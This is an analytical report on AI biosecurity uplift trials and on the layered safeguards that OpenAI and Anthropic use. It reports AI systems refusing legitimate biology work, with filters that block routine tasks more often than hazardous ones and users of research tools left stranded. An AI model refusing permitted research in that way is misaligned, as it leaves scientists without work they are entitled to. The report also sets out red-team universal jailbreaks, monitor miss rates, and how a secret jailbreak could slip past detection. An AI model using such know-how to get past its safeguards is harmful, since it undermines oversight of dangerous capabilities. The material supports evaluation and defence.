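OpenAI ran its trial in two waves. In the first, experienced testers without a background in biosafety tried out the method. For the second, a vendor recruited contractors with backgrounds in science or technology but not biology. Everyone spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing anthrax or the plant toxin abrin. In the first quiz, participants could use search engines and other resources but no AI language model. In the second, they could also use the agent. Graders gave partial credit according to how specific and complete each answer was.

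| Quiz | Search engine, no agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. The group sizes suggest that people who took one quiz without the agent took the other with it, so each row compares two different groups of people. OpenAI doesn't say whether it assigned people to these groups at random. Since everyone used the agent second, practice may have raised the scores with the agent, or tiredness may have lowered them.

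### What the scores can rule out

OpenAI measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual scores vary:

*d* = (average with the agent − average without it) / *s*

*s* is the standard deviation pooled across the two groups, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If *d* is 0, the agent makes no difference to the average. If *d* is 0.6 and the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the agent does better than about 73% of the people without it.

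OpenAI designed the trial to detect an effect size (*d*) of 0.6, which it called large, although researchers more often call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. OpenAI then tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6 and found no evidence that it was, with p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax.

The p-values are so close to 1 that they are evidence against a large effect. A test of whether the effect was *smaller* than 0.6 would have given p-values of roughly 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax, so the evidence is borderline for abrin and strong for anthrax. Failing to show a large effect would not by itself be evidence of a small one, because a very small trial would also have failed.

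OpenAI didn't publish its values of *d*, so those given here are estimates from its published table. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, and a standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size. For the abrin quiz, this gives standard deviations of about 13.5 points without the agent and 28 with it, or 22.7 when pooled. Dividing the 5.8-point difference by the pooled figure gives a *d* of about 0.26. The same steps give the other values below.

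| Quiz | Difference in points | 95% interval for the difference | Estimated *d* | Difference needed for a *d* of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | +5.8 | About −3 to 15 | 0.26 | About 14 points |
| Anthrax | −0.9 | About −13 to 11 | −0.03 | About 16 points |

A large effect is unlikely, but a small or moderate one is quite possible on either quiz. If the true *d* were 0.26, a trial would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. OpenAI's groups had 33 to 48 people.

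The averages may also hide differences between people. Scores on the abrin quiz were about twice as spread out with the agent as without it. Some participants may have done much better with the agent while others did worse, and those who did better would matter most for biosecurity. But scores on the anthrax quiz didn't become more spread out, and the abrin result could just reflect who was in each group. OpenAI didn't publish individual scores, which would help to settle this.

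### The safeguards and the time limit

The participants used a pre-release version of the ordinary product, which refuses dangerous requests. A refusal would have given them no help, even if the underlying model could have answered the question. The trial is therefore evidence of what a novice can get from the product in an hour with its safeguards on, but it provides little evidence of what the unrestricted model could do.

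OpenAI didn't report a matching trial with the helpful-only version. Such a trial would have separated the two explanations, because a large gain only without safeguards would have shown that the safeguards were preventing the gain. OpenAI presented the quizzes as "some additional reassurance" about the product and cited them when it argued that users were unlikely to extract dangerous material gradually.

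The time limit probably made the agent less useful. Participants had 60 minutes for 10 to 15 questions, or four to six minutes per question, while deep research took 5 to 30 minutes to write a report. A participant could have submitted several questions at once, but would have had little time to read the results or follow up on them. OpenAI expected a real attacker to need the model for weeks or months. Its threat analysis centred on a respiratory virus, whereas abrin and anthrax don't spread readily from person to person.

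### Anthropic's two-day planning trial

Two months earlier, Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 by giving groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The others also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and could use the Research tools in Anthropic's Claude app, which search the web over many steps. This trial was therefore a closer test of an unrestricted deep research product than OpenAI's quizzes were. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

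The control group averaged 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reports uplift as a ratio, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but close enough that Anthropic couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards.

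This caution was sensible, because the ratio is very imprecise. Anthropic reports the averages for the control group and the Opus 4 group with a margin of ±13 points, but doesn't say whether that is a standard deviation or a confidence interval. Either way, the plausible range for the ratio runs from below 2 to above 3.5, which includes the 2.8 limit. The upper limit of 5 was impossible to reach, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans from everyone with Claude would have produced a ratio of only 4.

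The effect was still very large by OpenAI's measure. The 38-point gap corresponds to a *d* of roughly 2 or 3, several times what OpenAI's trial was designed to detect. The exact size is uncertain because the groups were so small, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Every participant still made at least one critical error, though Anthropic says the plans written with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer such errors. Anthropic also considers written plans a much weaker guide to real attacks than readers might assume from the scores, because an attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill.

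The two companies' trials differed in length, task and model, which may all have contributed to the gap between their results, so it is unclear how much of that gap came from the safeguards. But Anthropic's result makes it harder to interpret OpenAI's as evidence that mid-2025 AI systems had little to offer a novice. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited Anthropic with the only such trial among the seven companies it compared, so OpenAI had few other published results to draw on.

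### Earlier trials with weaker models

OpenAI had run an earlier uplift study with GPT-4 in 2024. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the study had 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement in accuracy over using the internet alone, which was not statistically significant. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* says that the experts in the study were given a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions without refusing. The experts' result is therefore a much better measure of the model's knowledge than the ChatGPT agent quizzes are.

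The research organisation RAND had also found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI. Its study had only 15 teams and tested models from the summer of 2023. These early results fit the view that models then offered little beyond a search engine, but neither study could have ruled out a modest effect.

### Later trials on paper

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains for novices. Researchers at Scale AI, which tests and supplies data for AI models, worked with SecureBio and others to give novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People in the AI condition could use several models from early and mid-2025, as well as Gemini Deep Research once an hour. The trial didn't measure Gemini Deep Research's contribution separately.

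Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. AI raised the adjusted average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On SecureBio's virology troubleshooting questions, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts who could use the internet scored 22.2%.

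The result is less reliable than one from a fully randomised trial of the same size. The study had 57 participants, but only ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the written and multiple-choice questions. The researchers alternated these ten between the two conditions instead of randomising them. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and mostly did one coding task each, under a randomly assigned condition. With so few people answering the written questions, a handful of unusually skilled AI users could strongly affect the overall figure.

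On one long virology task, AI made no clear difference. Novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that giving all participants the key scientific paper removed much of the AI's advantage, because nobody had to find it. This explanation fits SecureBio's finding that ChatGPT agent's main strength was locating and combining sources, but it is tentative because some models refused parts of the task and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

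The study is also relevant to safeguards. Zhang and colleagues write that 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting the information they needed, but this figure actually counts participants who gave no indication of difficulty. Some may have met a refusal and not mentioned it. Still, their large gains would be hard to explain if refusals had blocked most of the useful answers.

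A much larger trial found no such benefit in biology. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Several of the researchers work at Amazon, so this is another developer's study. They used an unnamed model that had not yet been released. About 140 people worked on the biological scenario. Each had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a biology degree, so they fit OpenAI's definition of a novice better than a contractor who has never studied biology.

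Some participants planned with only a search engine, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. The experts who graded the plans didn't know which ones had involved the model. Uplift was smallest in biology, and only the radiological plans improved enough to meet the researchers' definition of material uplift. After the developers added safeguards, the model no longer met that definition in a repeat of the test.

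Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant after a correction for the many measures, amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Their finding of "no material uplift" therefore doesn't rule out smaller gains, or gains in only one kind of plan. But the trial had far more participants than Anthropic's, and its result is a good reason not to assume that every capable model will produce gains as large as those from Claude Opus 4.

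### Trials in the laboratory

Few trials have asked novices to do the practical work. Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people in 2024 and saw no sign that Claude helped. All of them, including those who had only the internet, did surprisingly well on the basic tasks, which left little room for Claude to improve their results.

Only one of these trials used ChatGPT's deep research mode in a laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology. The participants were asked to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein, a routine task that takes about three days. Five could use only the internet, while the other five could also use ChatGPT o1 and were encouraged to use deep research.

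Three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT had made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five in the ChatGPT group had succeeded. The paper gives the control group's total as three, but the successes it describes add up to two. Specialists helped anyone who got stuck, so the trial can't show what a novice would manage alone. Some participants said ChatGPT's long answers slowed them down.

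*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their safety classifiers were off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to learn a series of tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and got no instruction beyond safety and AI training.

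The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because there were far fewer successes than the researchers had expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI.

Other measures suggested that AI helped modestly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely,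 with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports "some confidence there was not a large effect", a similarly limited conclusion.

The participants' experience helps explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words. Participants with AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping them. More than half of those without AI learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Practical skill is therefore an obstacle, but beginners can learn some of it from public sources.

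The UK government's AI Security Institute reported stronger effects. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recovering a virus as those with only the internet, and it tested this in a real laboratory. This doesn't contradict Active Site's result, because a novice may write a workable procedure with AI and still be unable to carry it out.

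### Whether the trials support the 2025 precaution

OpenAI lacked definitive evidence when it treated ChatGPT agent as High, and the later trials don't provide it. None tested ChatGPT agent without safeguards, and none showed novices with AI completing anything close to a weapon. Most of Active Site's participants couldn't finish a simplified sequence of harmless tasks in eight weeks, even though the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials.

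The trials support OpenAI's decision to add extra safeguards to its agent. Anthropic's participants planned far better with an unrestricted model, and novices in the Scale AI study beat experts on some virology questions. The best laboratory trial found no significant benefit, which is a fair objection because an attack would succeed or fail in the laboratory. But that trial couldn't exclude an increase of two and a half times in success on a typical task, and its results appeared seven months after OpenAI had to decide. OpenAI would have needed much stronger evidence of safety to justify releasing the agent without the safeguards.

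The laboratory result may also not hold for newer models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and RAND reviewed the Active Site participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments or the wrong way to join them. Lack of tacit knowledge was therefore only part of the obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same kinds of problem. Only a new trial can show whether novices would now complete more of the work, but the failure of mid-2025 models to help them is weak reassurance about current products.

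## Tests of refusals, monitors and account bans

OpenAI relies on safeguards to keep ordinary users from getting the answers that specialists got from helpful-only versions. It trained ChatGPT agent to refuse dangerous biology requests and added automated monitors to block what the model fails to refuse. It also bans users who try to create a biological threat. Each layer missed some dangerous content in OpenAI's tests, and outside testers got past early versions several times before launch. OpenAI has published little since then about how the safeguards perform against real users. Biologists complain that the safeguards block ordinary research.

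### Dangerous advice and personal information

Deep research launched with safety training, a list of blocked sites, filters on its answers and monitoring for abuse. The outside tester who used it to find a violent group's communication channels showed one way a research product is hard to protect. A model that has mainly learned to refuse requests for instructions might not recognise the danger in a request for contacts.

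OpenAI also asked red teamers, people who probe a system for weaknesses, to draw risky advice, such as help with planning an attack, out of several models with web access and rank the answers by safety. OpenAI reported that the red teamers judged deep research safer than GPT-4o 59.2% of the time and safer than o3-mini 45.4% of the time, each plus or minus 3.9 points. Since 50% would mean no difference, deep research was somewhat safer than GPT-4o and perhaps slightly less safe than o3-mini.

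OpenAI turned the red teamers' conversations into an automated test that scores each answer separately, because a ranking doesn't show whether either answer was acceptable. Deep research answered safely 67% of the time, compared with 68% for o1, 61% for o3-mini and 40% for GPT-4o. The red teamers had instead ranked deep research slightly behind o3-mini, so neither result is strong evidence about which of the two is safer.

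Unsafe answers appeared in a third of the conversations, which the red teamers had written to produce such answers. On OpenAI's standard set of forbidden requests, deep research answered safely 97% of the time. It was also less likely than o1 or GPT-4o to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Its resistance to a public collection of known jailbreaks was 93%, compared with 99% for o1 and 89% for GPT-4o.

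OpenAI's policy on personal information is stricter than the argument that public facts do no harm. Its models should refuse to give a private person's home address even if the address is online. OpenAI tested deep research on this policy with and without its safeguards:

| Test set | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 55 hand-written examples | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 200 computer-generated prompts | 0.98 | 0.78 |

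The safeguards cut failures on the 55 hand-written examples from about 17 to 2, but with so few examples, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 12%. A test that scores one prompt at a time would also miss a user who asks about someone's employer, relatives and hobbies in separate requests that each seem harmless.

By July 2025 OpenAI's models passed the standard refusal tests almost perfectly, so OpenAI wrote a harder set of longer conversations that resemble real use. It reported that ChatGPT agent scored higher than o3 in all 11 categories. The agent answered safely in 93% of conversations about violent wrongdoing, up from 84% for o3, and in 99% of those about extremism, up from 92%. The two scored nearly the same on personal data. They were also about equally resistant to known jailbreaks, so the gains came mostly from handling long conversations better.

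### How ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards work

OpenAI based the agent's biological safeguards on its analysis of how an attack might unfold. It listed dozens of tactics an attacker might use at different stages, and the weaknesses in its own product they might exploit. Blocking individual answers would not be enough to deal with some of these weaknesses, such as one person using several accounts, taking over someone else's or returning after a ban.

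OpenAI then sorted biological content into classes. Dual-use biology is work that could serve peaceful or harmful ends, and OpenAI divides it by how much practical help an answer would give:

- Biological weaponisation covers help that almost no legitimate user would need, such as getting a DNA order past suppliers' safety screening.
- High-risk dual-use biology covers help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent. Much vaccine and drug research falls into this class.
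- Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work or obtain materials.

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse every weaponisation request and never to give detailed, usable instructions on high-risk dual-use topics. The agent can still answer questions on those topics in general terms.

A fast classifier checks whether each user message, call to an outside tool and final answer is about biology. If so, a slower reasoning model determines which class the content belongs to and whether the user may see it. Checking the tool calls matters because a browsing agent could do something dangerous on a website and then give an innocent summary.

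Automated systems and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, also scan conversations for users trying to create a threat. OpenAI bans those users, tries to stop them from returning under other accounts and may contact the police in extreme cases. OpenAI explains in *Our commitment to community safety* that automated systems may not fully capture a user's intent, so reviewers consider the context. Banned users can appeal.

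A separate team repairs weaknesses that people find after launch. It collects reports of jailbreaks from social media, a bug bounty (a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws) and the agent's own traffic. The team checks that a jailbreak works and that the monitors missed it, then patches the system or finds that the model needs retraining.

The last part of the design is trusted access, which gives vetted customers detailed answers on dual-use topics. OpenAI still blocks their weaponisation requests.

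### How much each layer missed

OpenAI published a separate test of each layer. The key measure for the monitors is recall, the share of relevant content that a detector catches.

| Layer | Test material | Success rate | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Prompts by red teamers with relevant PhDs | 87.9% answered safely | 12.1% |
| Refusal training | Hard prompts resembling real use | 96.9% answered safely | 3.1% |
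| Topic classifier | A sample representing ordinary traffic | 96.0% of biology content caught | 4.0% |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult cases | 83.8% of dangerous content caught | 16.2% |

The refusal training was clearly better than o4-mini's, a model OpenAI had not rated High. O4-mini failed on 22.1% of the specialists' prompts and 9.5% of the others.

For a dangerous answer to reach the user, the refusal training has to fail and the automated checks have to miss the answer. The checks stop an answer only if the classifier recognises it as biology and the monitor recognises it as dangerous. If the layers make their mistakes independently, the share of the specialists' prompts that gets through is

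0.121 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024,

or about 2.4%. The same calculation for the hard prompts resembling real use gives 0.6%.

The assumption that the model and the monitor fail independently is doubtful, because wording that hides a request's purpose from the model may hide it from the monitor too. If the checks missed everything the model failed to refuse, 12.1% would get through, and if they caught all of it, none would. OpenAI's published rates are compatible with either extreme.

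OpenAI also used different test sets for the classifier and the monitor. It tested the classifier on ordinary traffic, where few people try to disguise biology, so the classifier might miss more of the specialists' prompts. It tested the monitor partly on jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, so the monitor might do better on typical requests. The system also checks several points in each exchange, so it has more than one chance to catch a problem. The 2.4% figure therefore only illustrates how layers can combine. A direct measurement would require running the same dangerous prompts through the complete system and counting how many succeed.

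At a failure rate of 2.4% per request, someone who made 30 independent requests would have about a 51% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. One answer is far from enough to build a weapon, though, and the monitors would on average have blocked about three of the other requests, giving OpenAI a reason to examine the account. Bans therefore matter most against persistent users, whom OpenAI considers the main threat.

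OpenAI tested its enforcement process on two days of red-team traffic. Every active red teamer ended up in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. The process can therefore catch people who attack the product intensively, but the test is weaker evidence that it would catch someone who asks a few careful questions a week. OpenAI did not report how long the bans took.

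### Outside attempts to break the safeguards

Outside testers looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. They are more dangerous than a prompt that happens to work once because an attacker could use the same method for every question in a long project.

Sixteen specialists with relevant PhDs attacked a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent. They sent OpenAI 179 submissions, 110 of which they considered unsafe, and 16 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. OpenAI says it either patched these 16 before launch or decided that the content was allowed. It doesn't say how many fell into each group, so the number of real failures could be well below 16.

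The 16 submissions are 9% of the total, but this is not the attack success rate, because the specialists submitted only conversations they thought worth reviewing, and one submission could contain several conversations. OpenAI did not publish the number of failed attempts.

The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds of testing and repair. Testing began with o3 and an earlier set of safeguards, and all seven jailbreaks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched the jailbreaks and planned to give the institute the updated system for more testing. The institute could read the monitor's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, so it had a considerable advantage over an ordinary attacker.

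The work continued until the release of GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute had by then produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of them about how OpenAI enforced its policies. The institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, it needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off many warnings.

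These warnings did not lead to a ban for the institute, because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the tests. A real attacker would probably be banned before finishing the jailbreak. But skilled testers could still find universal jailbreaks, so the institute's reassuring conclusion depends on bans working, including against attackers who spread their attempts over many accounts.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the agent. It found three partial weaknesses, each of which let testers get past some layers of the safeguards but not all. It warned that the safeguards depend heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasons and uses tools, which could become a single point of failure. FAR.AI still thought the agent was more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

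OpenAI also gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, early access to ChatGPT agent. The center found two security flaws, unrelated to hazardous information, that could have let an attacker take control of another user's session. OpenAI fixed both within one business day.

In late 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the biological monitors switched off. The model rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA screening, although earlier models had refused them under the same condition. Versions with the full safeguards refused these requests throughout the assessment, so the other layers compensated for the model's weaker refusals. Testing only the full system would have missed this weakness. OpenAI then supplied an updated model that refused every request on the test even without the monitors.

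### OpenAI's case for accepting the remaining risk

OpenAI claimed that, with its safeguards in place, users could not cause severe harm by the routes in its threat analysis. But it acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch. It considered this risk small enough because such jailbreaks are hard to find, people who look for them may get banned, and OpenAI expected to learn of publicly discovered jailbreaks and fix them.

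The argument relies on OpenAI's view that an attacker would need the model for weeks or months. If a project takes 200 dangerous requests, and each independently has a 1% chance of leading to a ban, the attacker has about a 13% chance of finishing without one. A jailbreak that OpenAI fixes after two days would also be of limited use.

But the chances of detecting each request may not be independent. A universal jailbreak that gets past the monitors once will probably get past them again, so the risk of detection might hardly grow with each request. Someone planning an attack would also have good reason to keep the jailbreak secret. OpenAI then wouldn't learn of it from social media or the bug bounty, and would have to notice it in traffic that its monitors had already passed as safe.

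OpenAI gave shorter answers to four other risks:

- Experts disagree about where harmless biology ends, so some dangerous content might fall on the permitted side. OpenAI said its policy errs towards refusing.
- A user might build up dangerous knowledge from many small, harmless-looking answers. Here OpenAI relied on its novice trial.
- Blocked information might appear briefly in the steps that the agent shows while it works. OpenAI thought it unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm, but published no measurements.
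- An organisation with trusted access might misuse the less restricted version or fail to protect it. OpenAI relied on strict conditions and vetting.

The case is fairly convincing for novices, who would need long-term help and would probably struggle to develop a jailbreak. It is weaker for trained biologists, because they need fewer answers and can phrase their questions as ordinary research. OpenAI had decided to protect against misuse by experts too, but its published tests don't show how well the safeguards distinguish a dangerous expert from a harmless one.

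### Misuse after release

Most of what the public knows about biological misuse of ChatGPT comes from journalists. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had found hundreds of users asking how to make poisons or biological weapons. ChatGPT gave some of them instructions that a high school student could follow, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Specialists in biology and terrorism later judged some of the answers dangerously accurate.

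OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. It told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons and that it refers cases to the police when it sees a credible real-world danger. It also said it can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information.

The report shows that some dangerous requests succeeded and that OpenAI noticed at least some of them. It doesn't give the share of attempts that succeeded, and OpenAI can't count the ones it never detected. The requests date from the summer of 2025 or later, when OpenAI was introducing new safeguards, so some of the answers may have come from models without them. It is also unclear whether any of the users were using deep research or agent mode. OpenAI defines high-risk dual-use biology by reference to self-replicating agents, so a question about an ordinary poison might not qualify.

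The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which covers the same investigation, reports that OpenAI employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, yet the company lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives also told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because this would hinder health researchers. OpenAI still treated its later models as High, but it has not publicly explained what the reported downgrade meant for GPT-5's safeguards.

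OpenAI has given few figures. Its plan *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) lists monitoring and abuse investigations among the company's safeguards but does not give the number of people banned or attempts blocked.

The bug bounty has not filled this gap. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions. OpenAI repeated the challenge for GPT-5 in September 2025 (*GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*, 2025). In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. It did not say whether anyone had won. Participants must sign a nondisclosure agreement, which helps keep working jailbreaks out of circulation but makes it harder for outsiders to learn how often the safeguards fail.

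Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026 and includes a chapter on biology. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that in 30 days the company identified about 35 separate research efforts that might be a cause for concern. Anthropic described five cases in detail, on subjects including bird flu, toxins and the group of viruses that includes smallpox. The people involved were working scientists, some of whom had hidden the purpose of their research or got round Anthropic's restrictions on where people can use Claude.

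In another case, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that the proposed research aimed to change how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. People apply for grants openly, so this could have been an ordinary, if risky, research project. Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic stopped the work even though it acknowledged that it could not tell whether the research was legitimate.

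These cases show that the difficult decisions can involve trained people whose requests resemble normal science, though they don't prove that anyone tried to make a weapon with Claude. Anthropic says the safeguards on its 2025 models were mainly there to stop novices from recreating known weapons, and that it has tightened them because newer models can help with more complex research. A stricter rule for such requests will stop more of the dangerous experts, but also more of the legitimate ones.

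### The cost to legitimate biology

OpenAI set the monitors to catch as much dangerous content as possible, even if they also blocked some harmless work. In its difficult test set, about 35% of what the reasoning monitor flagged was allowed content. Before launch, the red teamers reported 25 cases in which ChatGPT agent seemed too cautious, more than the 16 submissions that exceeded the risk threshold.

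False alarms are likely to make up a much larger share of flags in real use, where dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 biology conversations is dangerous, and a monitor catches 84% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 21 of every 1,000 conversations, and about 20 of those would be harmless.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks based on published biology and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for the hazardous ones. Most combinations refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

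The design of the test partly explains this gap. Wintermute and colleagues chose routine tasks that often contained alarming words, such as "pathogen", and wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid such words. Systems would probably refuse fewer requests in a random sample from biologists. But systems that refused more of the hazardous tasks also refused more of the routine ones (the correlation between the two rates was 0.91). The stricter systems were therefore more cautious in general and not much better at telling the two kinds of task apart.

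Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had examined the data. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only another 4%. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge the risk of a task instead of carrying it out, some spotted slightly more of the hazards, though this result is tentative because so few tasks got past the filters. The finding somewhat supports OpenAI's use of a reasoning model as its second check, since a hazard that appears only in the data can't be found from keywords.

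*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small test from September 2026, in which a researcher asked several models to search the literature and write a report on a method for removing human cells from patient samples. People give deep research products very similar tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 answered, and a molecular biologist scored its report 75%. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored 85%, and one of their reports cost five cents and took less than four minutes. One question and one grader can't establish which model is best, but the test shows how easily a biologist can find another tool after a refusal.

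Attackers can also switch to another model. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that OpenAI refused to help a user plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The user's later reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. Refusing biology requests still helps if the alternatives are less capable, because a worse answer might delay an attacker by months. This benefit shrinks as open-weight models improve, but the refusals still hinder legitimate researchers.

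Trusted access is OpenAI's main response to that problem. In May 2026, OpenAI extended access to its biology model to vetted developers and US government partners (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). The June plan offers stronger capabilities to government teams, national laboratories, companies, academic groups and nonprofits that have suitable expertise and controls. OpenAI can narrow or withdraw access, and approved uses exclude dangerous research that makes pathogens more harmful.

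Researchers who pay for their own accounts may not benefit from trusted access. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, a virologist in Taiwan reports being unable to apply because their university has no institutional account. The virologist had asked whether acidity changes inside infected cells, and the system blocked the answer. Other users report interruptions during diabetes research and while proofreading a manuscript. People with complaints are more likely to post, so the discussion doesn't show how common these problems are. One doctoral student suggested that OpenAI verify individual researchers each year through background checks, academic records and publications. That would help scientists outside large institutions, but OpenAI couldn't rely on an employer to supervise how they use the answers.

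## How outside reviewers judged the findings and their publication

Most outside reviewers supported OpenAI's decision to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology, including some who thought its tests showed little. Sceptics, including a scholar of past weapons programmes, argue that AI companies overrate what written information can do. Reviewers were more critical of how the companies published their findings. OpenAI and Google each released a leading product or model weeks before its safety report, and most developers of AI agents have published no safety results for them.

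A company can reach a sound conclusion and publish it late, or publish promptly and reason badly, so the two complaints need separate answers.

### Support for acting before proof

*ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, by Nikki Teran, was the warmest review. Teran is a consultant at NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. She praised OpenAI for giving the High rating without definitive evidence, for its detailed system card and for its use of outside testers, and she recommended the approach to other developers. But she wrote that the "real test" would be how the protections performed in practice. She wanted to know how well they would resist jailbreaks, how quickly OpenAI could spot and stop an attacker, and whether trusted access could vet researchers without hindering legitimate work.

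Teran mostly praised OpenAI's process and did not examine its test scores. She wrote that OpenAI had "discovered" that an attacker would need weeks or months of help, but OpenAI had called that analysis sensitive to its assumptions. Her questions have proved more justified than her praise, because journalists later reported that ChatGPT had given some users usable instructions for poisons or biological weapons, and OpenAI has still not published how long it takes to detect an attacker.

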